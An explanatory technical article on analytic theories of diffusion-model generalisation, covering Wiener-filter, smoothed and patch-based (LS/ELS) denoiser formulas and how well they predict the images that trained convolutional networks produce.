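The limit of 20 is much higher than Wang and Vastola's 1.08 because it comes from a stricter measure. An error of 0.05 at σ = 20 is less than 0.001% of the squared score, while 1% of the squared score at σ = 1.08 corresponds to an error of 0.11. Networks are thus linear by the stricter measure above σ = 20, and close enough to linear for the formula to approximate their paths down to a σ between 4 and 2.

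The gap at intermediate noise also depends on how much a network can memorise. Li and colleagues trained the same network design on as few as 68 and as many as 70,000 faces, and the networks trained on more faces were closer to the Wiener filter. Among networks of 64,000 to 64 million parameters, all trained on 1,094 faces, the smaller ones were closer to the filter. Architecture mattered less, as simple U-Nets and diffusion transformers, each trained at a single noise level, were about equally far from the filter.

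### What separate training sets share

Wang and colleagues, who attribute the agreement between separately trained networks to shared means and covariances, also work out how much data such agreement requires. On average, a Wiener filter computed from n images behaves like one computed from unlimited data at a higher noise variance κ, given by

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-q/n},\qquad q=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

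The quantity q is roughly the number of components that the filter keeps. If n is 1,000 and q is 500, the noise variance effectively doubles. The filter then keeps 98% instead of 99% of a component 100 times stronger than the noise, but only 33% instead of 50% of a component as strong as the noise. Small training sets therefore give the right layout but too little fine detail, and pull pictures towards the mean.

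Real networks showed the same pattern. Those trained on 3,000 faces generated smooth faces that resembled the average face, with too little variance in the weaker components. This deficit disappeared with about 30,000 training faces. As training sets grew, agreement between networks improved mainly in the strongest components.

The linear theory predicts results for individual seeds less well. Its predictions of which seeds would produce the most disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the results for U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, and the actual disagreements were much larger than predicted. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to nonlinearity, since a deep network, unlike the filter, can use statistics beyond the mean and covariance.

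### Smoothing the optimal denoiser

Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, start from the optimal denoiser D* instead. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, so they imitate this tendency by averaging D* over M small random shifts of the input:

$$D_s(z;\sigma)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}D^*(z+s\,\varepsilon_m;\sigma).$$

The parameter s sets the size of the shifts. At high noise, D* is nearly linear, so the shifts cancel out and smoothing changes little. At low noise, D* jumps from one training image to another as z crosses the boundary between them, and smoothing turns the jump into a gradual transition.

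In the one-pixel dataset with values −1 and +1, D* returns whichever value is nearer when the noise is very low. If a sample is at 0.5 and one of four shifts carries it below zero, the four outputs are +1, +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 0.5, so the sample stays where it is instead of moving to +1. Scarvelis and colleagues prove more generally that, with small enough steps, every sample ends at the average of M training images, with repeats allowed. The formula favors groups of images that are close together.

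A two-dimensional experiment used 500 training points drawn from a checkerboard pattern. Moderate smoothing brought the samples closer to the true pattern than copying the training points did, but heavy smoothing spread the samples over the gaps between squares.

The researchers compared the formula with a trained diffusion model on photographs of butterflies at 128 by 128 pixels. The formula scored better on kernel inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (0.011 against 0.022, lower being better), though its butterflies had softer details. It ran on a laptop, while the network had trained for more than five hours on a graphics processor. Butterfly photographs suit the method because the insects are aligned, so averaging combines wings with wings. For faces, the researchers averaged compressed representations from an autoencoder instead of pixels, and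 the formula beat a variational autoencoder (0.092 against 0.108).

None of these experiments tested whether the formula and a network turn the same seed into the same picture. One of the speed-ups would prevent a fair test, because it starts the sampler late, from a randomly chosen training image with a little noise added, so that choice, rather than the seed, determines the picture. The results show that smoothing can generate new images without a network, but not that networks generalize in this way.

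### Edges, alternatives and adaptive bases

A Wiener filter removes the same share of fine detail everywhere in an image. With noise at σ = 1, it keeps 20% of a fine pattern with variance 0.25, whether the pattern belongs to the outline of a face or to noise on a blank wall. Keeping the outline sharp would require keeping more detail there than on the wall, but the filter cannot adjust to what a particular image contains. Sharp edges are also hard to generate with the filter, because they need many fine and coarse waves to line up at one place and the filter sets the amount of each wave independently.

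The filter also can't select one of several alternatives. On the one-pixel dataset it is D(z) = z/(1 + σ²), and a sample at 0.5 when σ = 1 finishes at 0.35, far from either training value. The optimal denoiser would take the same sample to +1. For full images, negating the seed reflects the output about the mean image, so the filter is as likely to produce a kind of photographic negative as the original. Smoothed formulas can select a group of training images, but if the edges in those images don't line up, their average looks like a multiple exposure.

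Wang and Vastola grouped the training images into clusters, gave each cluster its own Wiener filter, and combined the filters with weights that depend on z. One cluster gives the ordinary filter, and one cluster per image gives the optimal denoiser. Adding clusters brought the formula closer to the networks' scores at most noise levels, but at low noise the match on CIFAR-10 worsened beyond about 100 clusters, as the formula came closer to copying training images.

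Networks adapt much more finely than this. Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined networks without additive constants, whose output can be written exactly as

$$D(z)=\sum_k m_k(z)\,\big[e_k(z)\cdot z\big]\,e_k(z),$$

where eₖ(z) and mₖ(z) are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian, which they treat as symmetric. This is shrinkage again, but both the patterns and the amounts kept now depend on the noisy image. For an ideal denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the possible clean images given z, divided by σ². In the Gaussian case that covariance is the same for every z, so the patterns never change.

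For a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of each face and through its smooth regions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. The network can keep detail along a face's outline while removing it from a cheek.

To find out whether these patterns come from the data or from the network, they trained networks on artificial images. On images of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which such patterns are known to be nearly optimal, the network's error fell with the noise at the best possible rate. On images of disks that varied only in position, size and two brightness values, an ideal denoiser at low noise would keep five patterns. The network also kept waves along the contour and in the background, and denoised less well as a result. It also did much worse on faces whose pixels had been shuffled in the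 same way. Shuffling would not change how well a Wiener filter denoises, because the covariance matrix is shuffled along with the pixels.

Adaptive bases also have limits as an explanation. Li and colleagues found them only at noise levels between about 0.1 and 10. Above that range, the leading patterns were the principal components of the training set, as the Wiener filter predicts. They also point out that ordinary diffusion networks have additive constants, so the Jacobian doesn't fully determine their output. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports evidence of harmonic patterns in convolutional U-Nets but none in a diffusion transformer. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give no formula for the patterns, so obtaining them for a given image requires differentiating the trained network.

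## Formulas that see only a patch of the image

The Wiener filter cannot select among alternatives, and the smoothed formulas can only blend whole training images. A formula that takes different parts of a picture from different training images would avoid both problems. Kamb and Ganguli derive one by finding the denoiser with the lowest training loss among those a convolutional network could compute. They work out the best denoiser under each of two properties of such networks, translation equivariance and locality, and then under both together.

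### Equivariance alone

A denoiser is equivariant if D(Tz; σ) = T D(z; σ) for every shift T. To make this exact, suppose pixels pushed off one side of the image reappear on the opposite side. A 32 by 32 image then has 1,024 different shifts.

Shifting a noisy image and a training image together doesn't change the distance between them. If the denoiser is equivariant, it doesn't change the squared error either. The training loss is therefore the same whether the training set holds the original images or copies that have all moved by T. Averaging over T, the loss also equals the loss on an enlarged training set that contains every shift of every image. The best denoiser of any kind on the enlarged set is its optimal denoiser:

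$$D^{\text{ES}}(z;\sigma)=\sum_{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{T,i}(z)\,Tx_i,\qquad w_{T,i}(z)\propto\exp\!\big(-\|z-Tx_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big).$$

The weights sum to one over all images and shifts. This denoiser is equivariant, so no other equivariant denoiser can achieve a lower error on the original set.

The formula is still an optimal denoiser, but for a training set that also includes shifted copies of each image. Each sample still ends at one member of that set, so the only new images the formula can produce are training images in new positions. Kamb and Ganguli prove the same result for other symmetries, such as the rotations built into some networks that generate molecules.

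### Locality alone

Let Ω_p be a square patch of pixels centred on pixel p, and let z_{Ω_p} be the part of the noisy image inside it. A denoiser is local if its output at p depends only on that patch, D_p(z; σ) = f_p(z_{Ω_p}). The function f_p may differ from pixel to pixel.

The squared error is a sum over pixels. As *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* points out, the training problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each pixel. Pixel p contributes

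$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int \mathcal N(z;x_i,\sigma^2I)\,\big\|f_p(z_{\Omega_p})-x_i(p)\big\|^2\,dz,$$

where x_i(p) is the value of training image i at p. The noise is independent at every pixel, so the Gaussian density is a product of one factor per pixel. The error term does not involve the pixels outside the patch, and their factors integrate to one. This leaves an integral over possible noisy patches u:

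$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int \mathcal N(u;x_{i,\Omega_p},\sigma^2I)\,\big\|f_p(u)-x_i(p)\big\|^2\,du.$$

From here the argument is the same as for the optimal denoiser, with patches in place of images. It gives the local score formula, or LS:

$$D^{\text{LS}}_p(z;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^{\,p}(z)\,x_i(p),\qquad w_i^{\,p}(z)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|z_{\Omega_p}-x_{i,\Omega_p}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-\|z_{\Omega_p}-x_{j,\Omega_p}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

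The formula measures the distance between the noisy patch and the patch at the same position in each training image, turns these distances into posterior weights, and uses them to average the training images' values at the patch's centre pixel. If the patch covers the whole image, the formula is the optimal denoiser.

The superscript p means that LS computes separate weights for each pixel. The optimal denoiser computes one set of weights for the whole image, so every pixel moves towards the same training image. In LS, the weights around the left eye of a face can concentrate on one training image and those around the chin on another. Two pixels whose patches don't overlap have no effect on each other within a sampling step, but over several steps they can influence each other through the pixels between them.

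With smaller patches, the noise also has to fall further before one training image gets all the weight. For whole images at σ = 0.3, a difference of 1.8 in squared distance gave the nearer image about 22,000 times the weight. If that difference is spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, the difference for a 3 by 3 colour patch, which has 27 values, is only 0.016. The nearer image then gets 1.09 times the weight, so LS averages the two almost equally.

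### Locality and equivariance together

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a single function f has to serve every pixel. The loss now adds up the contributions of all the positions at which a given noisy patch u could occur, and f(u) has to minimize

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal N(u;x_{i,\Omega_p},\sigma^2I)\,\big\|f(u)-x_i(p)\big\|^2.$$

The minimum is again a weighted average, but over the patches at every position in every training image. Writing q for the position of a training patch gives the equivariant local score formula, or ELS:

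$$D^{\text{ELS}}_p(z;\sigma)=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{q}\exp\!\big(-\|z_{\Omega_p}-x_{i,\Omega_q}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)\,x_i(q)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{q}\exp\!\big(-\|z_{\Omega_p}-x_{i,\Omega_q}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

Kamb and Ganguli derive the same formula using the score. Their f is the gradient, with respect to the centre pixel, of the log-probability of noisy patches from random positions in random training images.

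The table compares the four formulas on CIFAR-10, with all 50,000 training images and wrap-around borders.

| Constraint on the denoiser | Candidates compared at each pixel | Possible samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (optimal denoiser) | 50,000 whole images | training images |
| Equivariance | 51.2 million shifted images | shifted training images |
| Locality (LS) | 50,000 patches from the same position | mosaics in which every piece keeps its original position |
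| Both (ELS) | 51.2 million patches from all positions | mosaics with pieces from anywhere |

Adding equivariance to locality makes the formula more flexible in what it generates, though it may look like a restriction. LS can only put an eye where some training image had one, whereas ELS can put it at any position because it does not use a patch's location in the image.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument beyond Gaussian noise, to models that work on discrete tokens and corrupt an image by replacing some tokens at random. The number of mismatched tokens takes the place of squared distance. Discrete data also make it easy to see how much locality simplifies the problem, since a 32 by 32 black-and-white image has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values and a 3 by 3 patch has 512.

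### How borders reveal position

Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros rather than wrapping around at the border, and this breaks exact equivariance. A noisy pixel is almost never exactly zero, so a row of exact zeros in a patch must be padding, and its place in the patch shows how far the centre pixel is from the border.

Kamb and Ganguli adapt ELS by changing the dictionary, the set of training patches that the formula averages over. A patch with no padding can match any training patch without padding. A patch that overlaps one edge can match only training patches at the same distance from the same edge, anywhere along that edge. A patch that overlaps two edges at a corner can match only training patches from the same position, because the padding determines exactly where the patch is.

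Niedoba and colleagues write out the translation sets for this rule, so the cases can be counted. The cases for a 32 by 32 image are listed below, with the number of positions that each pixel's patch can match in brackets.

| Patch size | Interior pixels | Edge pixels | Corner pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 900 (900) | 120 (30) | 4 (1) |
| 9 × 9 | 576 (576) | 384 (24) | 64 (1) |
| 17 × 17 | 256 (256) | 512 (16) | 256 (1) |
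| 31 × 31 | 4 (4) | 120 (2) | 900 (1) |

ELS and LS are identical for corner pixels, which make up 900 of the 1,024 pixels when patches are 31 by 31. The formulas use patches of about this size at high noise, when the layout of the picture forms, so an ELS formula with zero-padding has nearly complete information about position at that stage. It loses this information only as the patches shrink.

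Wrap-around borders remove all information about a patch's position in the image. Kamb and Ganguli trained a network with such borders on handwritten digits, and both the network and the matching version of ELS produced images that looked more like a texture of pen strokes than like single digits.

### Many images from two

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the local formulas with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With 3 by 3 patches and wrap-around borders, every training patch is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), so LS and ELS give the same result.

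Let S be the sum of the nine noisy values in the patch around a pixel. The squared distance from this patch to the black patch exceeds the squared distance to the white one by 4S, so the ratio of the white weight to the black weight is exp(2S/σ²). The weighted average of +1 and −1 is

$$D_p(z;\sigma)=\tanh(S/\sigma^2).$$

This is the formula from the one-pixel example with the patch sum S in place of the single pixel value. If the patch holds five white pixels and four black ones, S is 1.

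| White pixels in the patch | σ = 3 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.32 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A narrow majority barely moves the estimate away from grey at high noise, but it determines the colour at low noise. The optimal denoiser for these two images has the same form, except that its S is the sum over the entire image. Every pixel therefore gets the same estimate, and the sample turns completely black or completely white.

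With patches, different regions of the image can become different colours. Two adjacent pixels share six of the nine values in their patches, so they usually get similar estimates and move in the same direction. Pixels three or more columns apart share none. Random noise therefore develops into separate areas of black and white, and the sample stops changing once every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch.

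Many images meet this condition. One example is a white 4 by 4 square without its four corners, on a black background. Each of its 12 pixels has at least five white pixels in its patch, and every black pixel nearby has a black majority. A single white pixel fails because the other eight pixels in its patch are black, and a full white square fails because each corner pixel's patch has four white pixels, including the corner itself, and five black. Copies of the cornerless square remain stable side by side if one row or column of black separates them, so a 32 by 32 image has room for 36 of them on a grid. Each place can be filled or empty, so this pattern alone gives 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, images.

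The sampler can reach all of these images. Near any one of them, the low-noise estimates all point towards it, and following the sampler's equation backwards from there leads to a seed that produces it. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the area of the picture, because separate regions vary independently.

### What a finished sample must look like

The optimal denoiser's samples must end at training images because its sampler runs with an exact score, but this argument fails for the local formulas. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such a formula is exact for patches, but estimates assembled from overlapping patches are not in general the score of any distribution over whole images.

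A score is a gradient, so the effect of pixel q on the estimate at p must equal the effect of p on the estimate at q. The two-image example violates this condition. Suppose p and q are neighbours with patch sums of 1 and 3, and σ = 1. The derivative of tanh(S/σ²) is then 0.42 at p and 0.01 at q, so a small change in q changes the estimate at p by 0.42 times as much, while the same change in p changes the estimate at q by 0.01 times as much.

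Kamb and Ganguli therefore prove a separate theorem about finished samples, which applies to LS and to ELS with either kind of border. If the sample z and its rate of change both approach finite limits as the noise goes to zero, then each pixel in the finished image has the centre value of the training patch in that pixel's dictionary that is closest to the pixel's surroundings. They call images with this property locally consistent and describe them as patch mosaics.

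The proof takes two steps. In the notation used here, the sampler follows

$$\frac{dz_p}{d\sigma}=\frac{z_p-D_p(z;\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

The denominator goes to zero, so the rate of change can stay finite only if z_p − D_p also goes to zero. This means the finished pixel must equal its own denoised estimate. As σ falls, the posterior weight concentrates entirely on the nearest patch, and D_p becomes the centre value of that patch. This gives the theorem that the finished pixel equals the centre value of its nearest patch. In the two-image example, the nearest patch is the one with the majority colour, which is the condition used above.

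The formula copies only the centre pixel of the closest-matching training patch. The other pixels in the generated patch are copied from their own closest matches, possibly in other training images, so the generated patch may resemble its nearest training patch without being identical to it. Every pixel value in the finished picture still comes from some training image.

Kamb and Ganguli assume without proof that the limits exist. When a formula is not a gradient, the proof does not rule out a pixel whose closest patch keeps changing as σ falls. The proof also needs one patch to be strictly closer than the rest. In the one-pixel example, a sample that starts at exactly 0 stays there, halfway between the two training values. Random noise would almost never produce that starting value, so ties of this kind matter little in practice.

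A real sampler takes finite steps, which causes visible exceptions to the condition. In the last step, all pixels take their denoised values at once, so each value is based on surroundings that change in the same step. Kamb and Ganguli show two-colour samples, made with overly large steps, in which a few pixels differ in colour from most of the pixels around them. They expect trained networks to satisfy the condition only approximately.

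The theorem also does not determine which of the many possible mosaics a particular seed will produce. Finding out requires running the formula through all its sampling steps, and the result depends on the patch size used at each step.

### Choosing the patch size

One small patch size for all noise levels gives poor pictures. In *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models*, Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026) apply the optimal denoiser to the patches of a single photograph to generate variations of it. With a fixed patch size, their samples had the right structure at the scale of a patch but lost the photograph's overall layout. They solved this by generating a small version of the picture first and using it to guide larger ones. They also point out that non-local means, an older method for cleaning up photographs, uses the same weighted average as the optimal denoiser, but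 compares a noisy patch with the other noisy patches in the same picture.

Kamb and Ganguli keep the image at full size and change the patch size instead. They measured how strongly a network's output at the central pixel responds to each input pixel, and found that the responsive area shrinks during sampling from a wide region to little more than a 3 by 3 square. LS and ELS therefore need a patch-size schedule, with large patches at high noise and small ones at low noise.

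They take the schedule of patch sizes from the network they want to predict, using the calibration described earlier, which matches the formula's noise estimates to the network's by cosine similarity. At each step, they find the best patch size for each sampling run and use the median. The sizes never increase as the noise falls, and end at 3 by 3. Early in sampling, the U-Nets matched larger patches than the ResNets did, probably because the ResNets' receptive fields were at most 17 by 17 in these experiments.

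At high noise, this procedure relies on tiny differences. The noise estimate, (z − D)/σ, typically has values around 1. At σ = 10, an error of 0.1 in every value of D changes the noise estimate by only 0.01 and lowers the cosine similarity by about 0.00005.

Niedoba and colleagues repeated the calibration for their own comparison, but chose the patch size that gave the lowest squared error relative to a trained U-Net's outputs on 1,000 noisy test images. Their CIFAR-10 schedules show how quickly the patches shrink.

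| Noise level σ | LS patch width | ELS patch width |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 and above | 31 | 31 |
| 5.32 | 25 | 27 |
| 3.26 | 15 | 19 |
| 1.92 | 11 | 15 |
| 1.09 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.585 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.296 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.14 and below | 3 | 3 |

With a schedule like this, the theorem on finished samples applies to the last and smallest patches, so it guarantees consistency over three pixels. It does not constrain larger structures, which must carry over from earlier steps. Kamb and Ganguli use this to explain why their networks sometimes generate trousers with three legs: by the time the legs take shape, the patches are too small to contain more than one.

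Kamb and Ganguli had no way to predict the schedule when they published the formula. The receptive field sets an upper limit on the patch size but doesn't explain why the size falls so far below that limit. In their conference talk, they proposed that shrinking the patch keeps the model just short of memorisation throughout sampling. They reasoned that as the noise falls, it becomes easier to identify which training image a patch came from, and a denoiser that can identify the image copies it. A smaller patch makes this harder because it has fewer pixels by which to tell images apart.

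*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* turns this idea into a prediction. Picking out one of N equally likely images takes ln N units of information. At high noise, each pixel supplies an amount proportional to 1/σ², so a patch of width L supplies an amount proportional to L²/σ². Setting the two equal gives a critical width

$$L_c\propto\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

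Above the critical width, the formula memorises. Well below it, the formula does not use information that would improve its estimate, so the best patch width should be close to the critical one. In one example at σ = 1, patches 7 pixels wide worked best on a picture from outside the training set, and patches 5 pixels wide did worse. At a width of 15, the formula restored a training picture perfectly but failed on the new one.

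The schedules of Niedoba and colleagues roughly fit this prediction. The LS patch widens 3.6-fold as the noise level rises 4.9-fold, from σ = 1.09 to σ = 5.32. The prediction may also explain why ELS uses wider patches than LS. If the 1,024 shifts of each image count as separate images, ln N rises from 10.8 to 17.8, and the critical width should grow by 28%. In the table, the ELS patch is 27% to 40% wider than the LS patch at noise levels from 0.585 to 3.26. This agreement could be partly luck, because the overlapping shifts of one image are not independent and the widths are restricted to odd numbers.

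### Whether the theory needs training

Kamb and Ganguli write that their formulas turn noise into structured images "without the need for any explicit training process". This is true of generating images, since anyone with a training set and a plausible schedule can run LS or ELS and get new images without fitting a network.

Predicting what a particular network will generate, however, requires a schedule calibrated to that network after training. Kamb and Ganguli acknowledge this in the abstract of their conference paper, writing that the predictions hold "after calibrating a single time-dependent hyperparameter". That hyperparameter is a list of about 20 patch sizes, one per sampling step. They also make a smaller choice for each network, using whichever of LS and ELS fits better. ELS fit better in every case except a U-Net trained on faces.

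The formula therefore does depend on the network through its calibration, but two results suggest that this dependence explains little of its success. Kamb and Ganguli reused the schedule from their CIFAR-10 ResNet to predict a U-Net with self-attention, and the formula still predicted the U-Net much better than the optimal denoiser did. The schedule can also come from the data instead of the network. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* sets aside about 2,000 training images, starts at the lowest noise level, and enlarges the patch until the formula stops getting better at denoising them. It then moves to the next noise level and continues from the patch size it has reached. Other researchers derive both the shape and the size of the patch from the data, which raises the question of whether locality is a property of the network at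 all.

### The cost of comparing patches

The formulas replace training with a search over training patches, which takes a lot of computation. A 32 by 32 image with wrap-around borders contains 1,024 patches, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 contain about 51 million. ELS compares the noisy patch at each pixel with all of them, so one denoising step for one image takes about 52 billion comparisons, and 20 steps take about a trillion. Each comparison can involve hundreds of subtractions, since a 9 by 9 colour patch has 243 values.

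Zero-padding reduces the count to 45 million patches for an interior pixel with 3 by 3 patches and 29 million with 9 by 9 patches. Class labels reduce it more if the network takes them, because the formula then searches only the training images with the same label. For CIFAR-10, that means 5,000 images and about 5 million patches. LS needs only 50,000 comparisons per pixel, because it uses a single position in each image.

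The computation ELS needs rises steeply with image size, because a larger image has more pixels to denoise and more patches to search. For 70,000 faces at 64 by 64 pixels, one step takes about 22 times as many comparisons as on CIFAR-10. Niedoba and colleagues ran ELS only on CIFAR-10, partly for this reason and partly because it had done poorly on faces in earlier tests. Larger datasets require a way to find the few patches that matter without comparing them all.

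## Tests on convolutional networks

LS and ELS describe denoisers that use only a patch of the image at a time, so they apply most directly to convolutional networks without self-attention. These networks can't model complex pictures well, so Kamb and Ganguli tested the formulas on four collections of small, simple images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces (CelebA).

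### Ten networks and three formulas

Kamb and Ganguli trained two network designs on each collection. The ResNet has eight convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters. Each layer widens the receptive field by two pixels, so the final receptive field is 17 by 17. The U-Net works at three resolutions, and its receptive field is larger than the whole 32 by 32 image. Neither design contains self-attention. They also left out normalization layers, which rescale values using statistics of the whole image and so could carry information between distant pixels.

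Each network trained for 300 passes through its dataset. Only the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST networks took class labels. Two more ResNets, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10, had wrap-around borders instead of zero-padding. For each of the ten networks, Kamb and Ganguli calibrated separate patch-size schedules for LS and ELS and compared the formulas' finished images with the network's on 100 seeds. The table gives the median r². The formulas always used 20 sampling steps, while the networks used 150 in the three middle columns and 20 in the last.

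| Dataset and network | ELS | LS | Optimal denoiser | ELS, network at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, ResNet with wrap-around border | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| MNIST, U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| FashionMNIST, U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
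| CIFAR-10, ResNet with wrap-around border | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| CelebA, U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Locality accounts for most of the improvement over the optimal denoiser. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, adding locality raises the median from 0.42 to 0.90, and adding equivariance raises it to 0.95. In seven of the ten configurations, the better of LS and ELS beat the optimal denoiser on all 100 seeds. Kamb and Ganguli don't report scores for the harder baseline, the Wiener filter. When other groups later re-ran ELS, they got lower scores.

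The paper mixes results from 20-step and 150-step runs. The abstract gives 0.94, 0.91 and 0.90 for the best network on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, all from 20-step runs. The main text puts the ResNet's 20-step scores for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (0.90 for both) alongside its 150-step score for CelebA (0.96) and the U-Net's 150-step scores, which makes the two designs look about equally predictable. When both use 150 steps, the theory fits the ResNet better than the U-Net on every dataset, as expected, since the theory is based on locality and the ResNet is the more local design.

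Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* reported these results as an "average accuracy of 90%" and described the outputs as matching identically. The figure is a median r² of 0.90, which measures explained variance rather than accuracy and leaves a tenth of the variance in a typical picture unexplained.

The unexplained better match with 150-step networks occurs mostly with U-Nets. The extra steps raised the ELS score by 0.10 for the CelebA U-Net and 0.08 for the CIFAR-10 U-Net, but by at most 0.05 for any ResNet. The optimal denoiser's scores against the same networks rose by no more than 0.04 and fell for several networks, which suggests that longer runs don't simply produce pictures that are easier for any formula to match.

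### Networks with and without information about position

ELS fits as well as or better than LS for every network except the CelebA U-Net, where LS scores 0.90 and ELS 0.85. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to how much information about a pixel's position is available to each architecture. In the ResNet, the 256 pixels at the centre of the image have no border inside their 17 by 17 receptive field, so a single pass provides no information about their position. The U-Net's receptive field includes the borders for every pixel in the image.

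Position is useful information for CelebA because eyes, noses and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every photograph. LS can represent a network that combines a small patch with its exact position, but ELS cannot, because its patches no longer reach the border once they shrink. Consistent with this, the U-Net generated better-structured faces than the ResNet, and LS reproduced that structure more closely than ELS did.

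But this explanation came after the result, and it leaves unclear when a U-Net will use position. Clothes and digits are also centered in the frame, yet LS and ELS tie at 0.93 on clothing, and ELS leads by 0.01 on digits. These close scores may be weak evidence about the networks, because LS and ELS are almost the same formula when patches are large, and the U-Nets matched larger patches than the ResNets early in sampling.

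Wrap-around borders give a cleaner test because they remove position information. LS should fail here, since it places strokes only where training digits have them, while the network can draw strokes anywhere. On MNIST, the LS score falls from 0.82 to 0.36, and the ELS score falls less, from 0.94 to 0.77.

Kamb and Ganguli call the 0.77 anomalous and don't explain it. One possibility is that without borders the position of the strokes isn't fixed, so a small early error can displace a whole stroke. Two thin strokes a couple of pixels apart barely overlap, which lowers r² sharply. Photographs have broader patches of colour, which would explain why the same change of border lowered the ELS score on CIFAR-10 only from 0.95 to 0.94.

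### Trousers with three legs

The FashionMNIST networks sometimes generated trousers with too many legs, tops with three arms and shoes with more than one toe. ELS produced the same malformed garments from the same seeds.

The cause is the small size of the patches late in sampling. During the last 30% of sampling, when σ is below about 0.5, the best-fitting patches are less than about five pixels wide. Such a patch can show the edge of a leg, the fabric inside it or the gap beside it, and each of these looks the same whether the trousers have two legs or three. The class label doesn't help, because it only restricts the search to patches from other trousers.

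The match is good evidence about the cause of the errors, because ELS contains no trained network that could have learned the same fault in some other way. The evidence would be stronger with a count, since Kamb and Ganguli show matching examples but don't report how often the network produced an extra limb when the formula didn't, or the reverse.

Kamb and Ganguli also connect the result to the extra fingers in pictures from large image generators. Kamb told Quanta Magazine that those hands "smelled like a failure you'd expect from a [bottom-up] system", such as a growing embryo, in which cells respond only to their neighbours. *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, their 2026 conference abstract, describes such inconsistencies as a direct consequence of excessive locality. The experiments support this for small pictures of clothes, but many large generators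 include self-attention, which can link distant parts of a hand. ELS predicted the one network with attention in the original paper less well (0.77). Locality may contribute to extra fingers, but these tests don't establish that it causes them.

### Restoring damaged images

When a generated picture differs from the formula's, the cause could be the formula itself, the calibrated patch sizes, or errors that built up over many steps. Image restoration rules out the last two, because the network runs only once and the researcher can fix its receptive field in advance and give the formula a patch of exactly that size. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) extended ELS to image restoration in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*.

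They model a damaged image as y = Ax + σε, where the matrix A describes the damage, such as blurring or missing pixels. Deriving the best local and equivariant restorer follows the same steps as deriving ELS. If the network receives y directly, the result at pixel p is

$$\hat x_p(y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_q \exp\!\big(-\|y_{\Omega_p}-(Ax_i)_{\Omega_q}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)\,x_i(q)}{\sum_i\sum_q \exp\!\big(-\|y_{\Omega_p}-(Ax_i)_{\Omega_q}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

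The formula damages every training image in the same way, compares the damaged patches with the patch around p, and averages the clean pixels at their centres. If A leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as ELS.

Engineers often apply a rough correction B, such as an approximate inverse of the blur, to the image before it reaches the network. The correction mixes the noise of neighbouring pixels, so ordinary squared distance no longer gives the right weights. The exponential then becomes the Gaussian density 𝒩(Q_p y; Q_q A xᵢ, σ²Q_q Q_qᵀ), where the matrix Q_p applies the correction and cuts out the patch around p.

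Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on removing noise, filling in a missing 15-by-15-pixel square, and reversing a blur. They used a U-Net, a ResNet and a "PatchMLP", which applies the same fully connected network to each patch separately. All three had wrap-around borders, about four million parameters and strictly limited receptive fields of 5 to 11 pixels. Each network trained on 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels from FFHQ, CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST.

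They measured agreement by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the error relative to the full range of pixel values on a logarithmic scale. At 25 decibels the typical error is 5.6% of the range, and at 30 it is 3.2%. PSNR doesn't convert directly into r² because it doesn't depend on the picture's contrast. For example, 25 decibels corresponds to an r² of about 0.95 if the pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the range, but only 0.68 for a blurry picture with a standard deviation of a tenth of the range.

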